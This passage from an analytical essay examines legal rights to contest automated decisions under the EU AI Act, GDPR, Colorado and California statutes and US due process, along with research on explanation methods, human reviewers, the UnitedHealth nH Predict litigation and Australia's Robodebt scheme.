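On a literal reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since August 2026. The Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and Article 86 had no separate one. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX with the other remedies, so postponing them does not in itself postpone Article 86.

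A deployer could still dispute this. Chapter III also contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, and the Commission proposed delaying that rule along with the duties. If no system is legally high-risk until that rule applies, Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the uses. Someone refused credit in late 2026 can therefore request an explanation under Article 86, but would be safer relying on the GDPR as well.

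Under a transitional provision, the Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only once the design of those systems changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might therefore not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation, even after 2027.

### Colorado's replacement statute

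Colorado passed a broad law on AI-assisted decisions in 2024. Press reports have since given several start dates for it, the last being 30 June 2026. Before that date, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court with the US Justice Department's support. On 27 April a magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

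The legislature replaced the law within weeks. The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the 2024 law is repealed, and covers decisions made from that day. The 2024 law formally remains in statute until then, but the state has been unable to enforce it, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as "never implemented". As of early December 2026, Coloradans therefore cannot yet use the new rights or enforce any under the old law.

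The rights may take effect before enforcement begins. The legal news site LawFuel reports that the pause in the xAI case extends to the new law, and that the attorney general does not intend to enforce it before the rulemaking is complete. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January. The state published a draft in August and a revision on 6 October. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a public hearing for 26 October.

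Businesses and consumer groups both wanted changes to the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this statement was not binding and gave businesses nothing to plan around. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

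Suppose Ruth applies for a flat in Denver in February 2027. The law covers housing, as well as jobs, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If the landlord refuses her and a screening score materially influenced the decision, the landlord has 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. Ruth can ask for the names of the system and its developer, and for the types and sources of data about her. She can also correct factual errors and request a review by a person with authority to change the decision.

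These rights have limits in her case. The eviction filing is real, so she has no factual error to correct, and the law does not require anyone to correct a score or a prediction. The landlord has to offer the human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and chooses the reviewer. If the scoring company's weighting of dismissed cases counts as a trade secret, the landlord may withhold it after telling her so.

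If the landlord ignores her, Ruth cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. If a violation can be fixed, the landlord normally gets 60 days to fix it before facing a case. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional employee. Ruth keeps her rights under other laws, including discrimination laws, but having a dismissed eviction case is not in itself a protected characteristic.

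The final rules could make her notice more useful. The August draft required deployers to give the principal reasons for a refusal and rejected vague references to "internal policies", according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the October draft, explains why specific reasons help in *Making review rights usable*, on the research site Contestability. A rejected job applicant can do little if told only that an employer considered "employment information". If the applicant learns that the record showed four months' experience and the job required twelve, they can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it.

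The four legal regimes compare as follows:

| Source of the right | Decisions covered | Reasons owed | Right to a new decision | Secret methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | Government decisions that take away liberty or property | Enough to prepare a challenge | A hearing, sometimes only afterwards | In Houston, the judge would end the policy and leave the secret intact |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | The procedure and principles actually applied | Human intervention and a right to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | An authority or court sees the material and decides what to disclose |
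| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions that rely on listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Other EU or national law may restrict the right |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Significant decisions that software materially influences | The decision and the software's role, with details on request | Human review where commercially reasonable | The deployer may withhold them but must say so |

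### What an explanation can prove

All four regimes rely on the idea that people who know how a decision was made can spot what is wrong with it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) tests that idea for the explanation methods that computer scientists use most.

Freiesleben and colleagues start from what the decision-maker is trying to do. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repayment from details such as income and past debts, and lends if the estimate is above a threshold. They sort the ways the bank can go wrong into four levels, from the strongest ground for reversing the decision to the weakest.

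| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refuses someone who would in fact repay | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true details do not justify the refusal, given the bank's own threshold | Wrong data in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about this applicant or someone similar | Counterfactual explanations and anchors |
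| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for this applicant or someone similar | LIME explanations |

The last two rows contain the standard explanation methods. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the applicant's details that would have changed the decision. LIME estimates which details pushed the score up or down for cases like the applicant's. An anchor is a set of details that almost always leads the model to the same decision. Any of these explanations is evidence of a mistake only when it conflicts with a reasonable expectation, such as that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision.

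Freiesleben and colleagues found a conflict of this kind when they trained a model on German credit records. The model rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a borrower safer, so something in the model is wrong, but this does not show that the bank should have approved the loan.

A simplified example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows why that does not follow. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 that equals an applicant's true probability of repaying, and suppose the bank lends when its estimate is above 0.5. The bank's faulty model doubles x for everyone below 0.5:

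- **Applicant A** has x = 0.20. The model estimates 0.40, so the bank refuses.
- **Applicant B** has x = 0.26. The model estimates 0.52, so the bank lends.

Suppose a bank refuses A a loan but approves B, who is almost identical except for a slightly higher value of some input x. The bank gives A a counterfactual explanation, truthfully saying that a slightly higher x would have got A the loan. A can fairly complain that two almost identical applicants were treated differently. But both are bad risks by the bank's own standard, so the mistake was to approve B. The explanation therefore proves that the bank made an error in a case close to A's, but not that it was wrong to refuse A.

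This weakens the protection in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The Court suggested that a company may tell people how different data would have changed the result, which closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. A company could satisfy the Court this way and still leave the customer without grounds for reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue for a broader reading of the GDPR, under which people could see their data, try alternative inputs, submit facts the model did not use and learn whether equally good models would give them conflicting results.

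The last of these is an unusual kind of evidence. Suppose the bank retrains its model 100 times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and gets 100 models that perform equally well. For one applicant, 70 of the models produce a refusal and 30 an approval. A model chosen at random has a 30% chance of being wrong if refusal is the right answer and a 70% chance if approval is, so the chance of an error is at least 30%, the smaller of the two shares.

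That minimum describes the bank's choice of model before anyone knows the result. It does not mean that a particular refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if the bank should have refused the applicant, its decision was correct. Disagreement among the models is therefore a good reason to review the file but a weaker reason to reverse the decision.

### Starting a review and winning it

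Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explicitly distinguish two standards. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should lead to a reversal. The two groups therefore disagree less about explanations than their conclusions suggest.

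One of Huang and Grote's examples, with invented figures added, shows how the two standards work. Aisha's bank refuses mortgages to people whose monthly debt payments exceed 43% of their income. She earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,800 towards debts, which is 36%. But the bank's file still lists a car loan of $500 a month that she has paid off, so the bank calculates 46% and refuses. It could truthfully tell her any of the following:

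- **She would have qualified with $400 more income a month.** Her recorded ratio would then be 42.6%. Aisha might start looking for a better-paid job, and the error would stay hidden.
- **She would have qualified with a ratio below 43%.** She can work out that hers is 36%, so she knows that something is wrong but not what. This is enough to trigger a review.
- **The file lists these debts.** Aisha sees the car loan at once and sends proof that she has paid it off. The bank recalculates the ratio at 36%, which is enough to overturn the refusal if the ratio was the only obstacle.

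Huang and Grote conclude that to deal with errors in the data, a bank should just ask applicants to confirm their records. This is the simplest and most useful approach, and it doesn't require explaining the model.

Counterfactuals are more useful when someone objects to the kind of reason behind a decision. If a candidate would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that fact alone may justify a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside because fairness researchers already discuss them widely.

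Even then, one counterfactual may not be enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. Knowing that a better result would have got him an interview would have helped, but he would still have had to show that his illness explained the result and had no bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point. Another applicant given the same explanation but without such reports would have had a weaker case.

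Discrimination can also appear only when characteristics are combined. A model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of changes. If each characteristic has one alternative value, three characteristics require seven tests and ten require 1,023. A company that chooses which results to disclose can pick harmless ones, a practice known as explanation hacking.

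Huang and Grote would let the affected person run a limited number of their own queries on the model. The limit is necessary because enough queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data, but people who do not know what to look for can waste the few they have. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, apparently because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. To use the explanation, he has to know enough medicine to see that the usual pattern does not fit him. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people case workers who understand the model and the field.

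Case workers cost money, and information about how a model works helps people game it, especially those who are well off. Some critics also see a double standard, since few institutions explain human decisions in such detail. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot afford to support a challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision. That reply is persuasive for mortgages but less so for a €10 phone contract, where a review could cost more than the contract is worth.

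Their approach also depends on the decision-maker wanting to get the answer right. A bank loses business when it rejects a good borrower, so it has some reason to welcome Aisha's evidence. But a Medicare Advantage insurer can save money by wrongly denying care. Even when the evidence should change its decision, the insurer may not reverse it unless someone else can order it to.

If Ruth has three years of rent receipts that the screening score ignored, they might persuade a fair reviewer to accept her despite the dismissed case. But they would not show that the rule is wrong. For that, she would need to know whether tenants with dismissed cases miss more rent than other tenants. She can't learn this from her own file or by querying the model. She would need payment records for thousands of other people, and none of these laws gives her a right to see them simply because a landlord refused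 her.

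## What human reviewers can and cannot correct

Many laws rely on a person to catch mistakes in automated decisions. From 2027, Colorado will let Ruth ask for a review by someone with authority to change the landlord's refusal. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court held that a judge may not use a risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. EU regulators have advised that GDPR Article 22 does not cover a decision if a person "reviews and takes account of other factors" before making it (Huq 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*).

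The GDPR does not explain how to judge the quality of that review, and a poor review can leave people worse off than no review. Suppose a bank employee signs a refusal after only glancing at it, and a regulator accepts this as a review. The applicant then has no effective human check and has also lost the right under Article 22 to demand one.

### What a reviewer needs

Ruth's reviewer might be a letting manager who has never used the screening software. To have real authority over her case, the manager needs information independent of the score. A manager who sees just the score and the word "refuse" can only repeat the refusal or guess. With Ruth's rent receipts and the court's dismissal order, the manager could form a separate opinion.

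A reviewer also has to understand what the score measures. In *Loomis*, a defense expert testified that the court did not know whether the software compared the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. A judge in that position can't tell how much to trust the score.

Reviewers also need time. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its PxDx system let company doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). If that is true, a doctor approved every denial but could not have read the files.

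Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree with the AI without being penalised. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits. The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the draft would sign it, while one who disagreed would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

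At five minutes per case, a referee could issue 96 rulings in an eight-hour day, compared with fewer than three before. A referee who agrees with the software only has to sign, but one who disagrees has to rewrite the ruling and attracts the agency's attention. Investigating these disagreements could be useful if the agency looks for faults in the software, because one referee's objection might then fix the same mistake in other cases. If the agency looks for faults in the referee instead, most referees will learn to sign rulings they disagree with.

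### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in the file. Huq mentions a 2010 oil pipeline breach in Marshall, Michigan, as a case where this bias arguably had catastrophic results. But in 2020 Huq found no strong evidence of it among people using machine learning in particular.

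People also reject machine output when they should accept it. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under pressure from residents, went back to human judgement, and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

By contrast, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Her reviewer could check a fact about one person, whereas Flint's officials had to predict what was underground at thousands of addresses. Two cases prove little, but people probably add most where they can see something that the software got wrong or never had.

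The number of times a reviewer disagrees with the software does not show whether the reviewer is helping. For a yes-or-no decision, let r be the share of recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and q the share of those overrides in which the software was wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = r × q − r × (1 − q) = r × (2q − 1)

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and the reviewer overrides it in 30% of cases. If the reviewer picks those cases at random, accuracy falls to 62%. If the overrides include every one of the software's mistakes, accuracy rises to 90%, even though a third of the overrides are wrong.

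### A judge with and without a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai et al., 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested how a risk score affects a judge's decisions. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or require cash bail. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that comes with a recommendation. The judge made the final decision in every case.

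The accuracy of bail decisions is hard to measure for the same reason that wrong insurance denials are hard to count. If the judge imposes cash bail and the person stays in jail, nobody learns whether they would have returned to court without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would have failed to return.

In an invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 700 in each on a signature bond. Of those released, 100 miss their court date when the judge decides without the PSA, and 90 do when the judge has it. The judge with the PSA must therefore have imposed bail on about ten more of the people who would have missed court, and on about ten fewer of those who would have turned up. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many people of either kind were in each group.

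In the trial, the judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following the PSA alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

An earlier paper on preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggests one reason. The PSA's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary, unless the county gave very great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. The paper also found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men rated as risky. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

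The trial covered one county, but its main result is typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. When judges largely decide as they would have anyway, this limits both the harm from bad scores and the benefit from good ones.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

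In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green claims that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, so the requirement does little to reduce harm. But it reassures officials and the public, who then examine the algorithm less closely. An agency can adopt a flawed system, point to the employee who supervises it, and avoid answering for the results. The employee may also be blamed, as a later section discusses.

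The Dane County judge's decisions were better than decisions based on the score alone, which is a counterexample to the strongest version of the first claim. Green's conclusion can still hold, because departing from a recommendation that seemed too severe did not make the PSA less severe in the next case. A county that relied on its judges to soften the recommendations would have less reason to ask whether the tool was any good.

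Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. The Dane County trial is an example of such evidence, but few agencies have run anything similar.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The central question in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth is whether doctors or software decided when to stop paying for patients' care. The software, nH Predict, comes from UnitedHealth's contractor naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

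Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that about 90% of such denials were overturned on appeal but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter traces the "90% error rate" often quoted online to this allegation, but as with the Medicare figures, the reversal rate among the few who appealed does not measure the error rate across all denials.

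UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as advisory. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors. UnitedHealth says these doctors review each patient individually under Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

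On this account, the tool could still influence the outcome. Coordinators make the final decision about when to review whether a patient still needs care, but they use the tool's estimates to help them decide. An earlier review allows coverage to end earlier, even if the doctor who ends it never sees the estimate.

Staff may also have had reason to follow the estimates. Potter cites reporting on internal documents showing that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have more room for judgement in individual cases, but a coordinator who often disagreed with the tool would still miss it.

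The inspector general found that, for prior authorisation requests in June 2024, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that were appealed. This is some of the strongest evidence against naviHealth, but it may have nothing to do with the company's nH Predict tool. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in those reviews in May 2023, and that doctors never relied on it to deny requests. If so, doctors made those denials without the tool, and it cannot explain the reversals.

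In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the company broke its promise about who would decide, without asking the court to decide whether each patient needed care.

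The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and of what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool. It does not have to disclose the source code or data. The order cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase does not show which of them caused it.

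No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, and the judge expressly left that question for later. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

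### California's rule for discipline and dismissal

California has tried to require a human check in employment law. The governor vetoed a first bill in 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), but signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement.

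Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer that relies *primarily* on it must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the software's output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

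When telling the employee about the decision, the employer must also send a separate plain-language notice. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the software used.

Suppose a warehouse dismisses Daniel because software rated him as slow. The reviewer could look at his supervisor's evaluations or talk to his colleagues, and might learn that his scanner was broken for a week. But the statute also lets the reviewer corroborate the rating with the data that produced it. Checking the rating against the scanner log it was calculated from can catch a miscalculation but not a faulty scanner.

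Measured against what a reviewer needs, the statute is strongest on the power to disagree:

| What a reviewer needs | What SB 947 provides |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Allowed, but the reviewer may use the software's own data instead |
| Time | No minimum |
| Competence | No required training or knowledge of the software |
| Permission to disagree | Yes, and the employer may not use an output that the reviewer rejects |
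| No penalty for disagreeing | A general ban on retaliation, which does not mention reviewers |

SB 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily", so employers will be the first to judge which duties apply. But once someone shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

Daniel cannot start that process in court himself. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Legislators removed both provisions. The final law also gives Daniel no right to a second decision. The reviewer checks the dismissal before Daniel hears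 of it, so he can't tell the reviewer about the scanner unless somebody asks him.

### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq thinks that the law should not give people a general right to have a human decide. Huq's argument concerns governments, which use software to make many decisions about liberty and basic income, and where the case for such a right should be strongest. It considers four possible justifications:

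1. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
2. People might need a human in order to take part in the decision and receive reasons.
3. Machine decisions might be badly reasoned, or treat people as statistics instead of individuals.
4. Relying on machines might have harmful effects on society as a whole.

Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right, as the discussion of statistics illustrates. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now, while a friend believes it is blue because she is looking at it. Only the friend's belief would change if the screen were a different colour. Penalties based on evidence like the owner's would not deter anyone, because behaving well would not change the evidence. Huq accepts this but replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not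 the individual's, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict rather than to establish what someone did.

Huq agrees that machine decisions may give governments and large companies more power over individuals. But scattered individuals are badly placed to resist that power by each demanding a human. Regular audits would also correct automation bias more reliably than waiting for the people affected to object.

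Huq would instead give people a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, from a system that does not use flawed training data, meets common industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Huq also argues that governments should not use machines where they lack good data or a sound measure of what they want to predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. Some people may prefer a machine, Huq adds, because someone claiming welfare, for example, might find software less humiliating than an official.

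Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that flaws in human judgement do not show that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that comparisons between the two leave out. Huq already excludes moral judgements from automation, so much of the disagreement is about which decisions are moral. Predicting whether a tenant will pay is empirical, but deciding whether a dismissed eviction case should count against her is partly a question of fairness.

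Another reply is that new rights do not need the kind of foundation Huq looks for. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights through moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. Those grounds could support a right to a human decision without proof that humans decide better.

Scepticism about the right to a human decision has persisted as European law has developed. Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) concludes that the right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other legal ways to protect people's agency. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as favouring better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that the public may eventually demand AI decisions.

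Huq's alternative leaves the gap that Kaminski and Urban saw in audits, since a well-calibrated model can still be wrong about Ruth. She would need somebody to look at her rent receipts. This supports having a human reviewer with the power to reverse a refusal, a narrower demand than having a human make every decision.

### Who gets a human reviewer

Human attention costs money, so organisations ration it. Levesque (2024) calls the result "analog privilege", where automated treatment is the rule and elites are exempt. In legal services, most people get "economy-class" software while the well-off pay for human representation. In content moderation, platforms process most posts in bulk and reserve human review for a select few users.

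A right to request human review can produce a similar pattern even when the review is free, because not everyone is sure that they are allowed to object. The Commonwealth Fund's billing survey found that people with low or moderate incomes were among the least sure.

Reviewing every case avoids this inequality but leaves little time for each one. Suppose an agency makes 12,000 decisions a year and can pay for 1,000 hours of review. It can give every file five minutes, as in Nevada's plan, or it can give 600 files 100 minutes each. If only people who complain get the longer review, the agency will learn mostly about mistakes that affect people confident enough to complain. It could instead reserve 200 of the 600 longer reviews for files drawn at random, including those of people who never objected.

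## When government rules are written into software

Even a careful reviewer of a government decision applies a rule that somebody else wrote. When officials decided cases by hand, they worked out much of what the rule meant in practice. When the rule is written into software, the system's designers do this work, and often a company the agency hires does it.

### From the caseworker to the designer

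In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how government rules were written into software at two Dutch agencies. For decades, a Dutch student who wanted a state grant had to convince an official with wide freedom to decide. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree.

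The student grants office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, mainly to store records and print decisions. Each step it automated forced staff to standardise the step before, because printed decisions needed fixed categories, which in turn needed standard information. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on employees typed in the forms and the computer made the decisions. An employee considered a case only if the student objected. Later, students began entering their own data, and the remaining staff mostly maintained the system.

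Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing. After 1990, cameras recorded most offences, a computer issued fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed that reduction. At first the collection agency did not print its telephone number on the fine.

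Software has the advantage that its decisions don't depend on whether an official notices who came by car. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that decisions complied much better with the law when software supported them fully. Most errors arose where software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

But somebody still had to decide what vague words in the statute meant and how one agency's data should fit another's. For example, the designers put one reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the software, and an administrative court later rejected it. A designer's reading affected every student in the country, while an official's odd idea about sewing affected only the students that official dealt with.

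Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to examine an agency's plan for turning a new law into software before the agency carried it out. They also proposed publishing the decision trees and adding hardship clauses that let a person point out circumstances the software has no field for. Without such clauses, they argued, a system that treats everyone alike can still be arbitrary because it is too rigid.

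### Rules that nobody proposed

US agencies follow different procedures for individual decisions and for general rules. A person who stands to lose a benefit gets notice and a hearing. Before adopting a general rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automated systems both decide individual cases and make general rules, but agencies provide neither set of safeguards. Programmers change rules when they translate them into code, and the public never sees a draft of the changes.

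Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. The software denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. Other mistakes favoured applicants, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. Caseworkers entered false data to make the software produce correct answers, and the official instructions for these workarounds filled 5,943 pages.

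Nobody had proposed an income limit for cancer patients, so nobody could object to one. Citron argues that courts judge whether an agency has adopted a rule by what the agency does. One federal court found that an agency had adopted a rule because it followed a supposedly non-binding policy in about 292 of 300 cases. By that standard, a programming mistake that software applies in hundreds of thousands of cases is also a rule, even if the agency says it was never a policy.

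The argument is strongest where a programmer has to choose between two defensible readings of a law, since public comment could improve that choice. It is weaker for plain mistakes. Colorado's officials already knew what the law on cancer patients required, so they needed better testing more than public comment. Citron also wants this kind of quality control.

Automation can also influence policy before anyone writes code. Citron reports that technology staff in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A rule with three yes-or-no questions is cheaper to program than one that requires a caseworker to consider a family's whole situation.

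### Buying a rule

Many agencies buy their software, and the terms of the contract determine much of what happens to the public. Texas hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Accenture to design and run its benefits system. The state expected the system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers. In a 2007 audit, the system gave the wrong answer in four of six food stamp cases, and Texas ended the contract that year. In Colorado, the contractor EDS did not test its software for mistakes in the rules, according to Citron, and programmers took two years to remove the illegal limits for cancer patients, even though newspapers had reported the problem.

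The state's formal authority over its rules never changed. But if an agency cannot read or edit its own software, it can change a rule only when its contractor updates the software. The Houston school district was in this position with its teacher scores.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) followed a workshop with officials, technology companies and lawyers who represent benefit claimants. It recommends that a government agency keep records of every version of the software, so that the agency can reproduce a decision when somebody challenges it. It also recommends that the agency be able to stop using the system, however much it has already spent.

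Lawfare's article of the same name adds that contracts should make contestability a core feature of the product and stop contractors from using trade secrecy to block challenges. The software's criteria should not replace the legal ones. If the law grants medically necessary care, an applicant should be able to prove necessity with facts that the software's questions did not cover.

These terms are much easier to get before the agency signs the contract. The officials who negotiate it are therefore making policy, though their work usually looks like an ordinary purchase and attracts little public attention.

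### Australia's Robodebt

Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a simple calculation to raise hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depended on those earnings. The tax office held a figure from each employer that often covered the whole year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how software looked for discrepancies between the two sets of figures. To calculate a fortnight's income, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered.

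Suppose Mia studies for the first half of the tax year and works for the second. The figures and the benefit rule here are simplified inventions. For 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives A$500 a fortnight. Then she finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, so her tax record shows A$26,000. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The software calculates:

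- averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- benefit due at that income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75
- supposed overpayment: 13 × (500 − 75) = A$5,525

With a 10% penalty, the demand comes to A$6,077.50, but Mia owes nothing. Her reports and the tax record are both correct, and the error comes entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The calculation would have been right for someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it.

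In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness to the later public inquiry explained that many people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to have them, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

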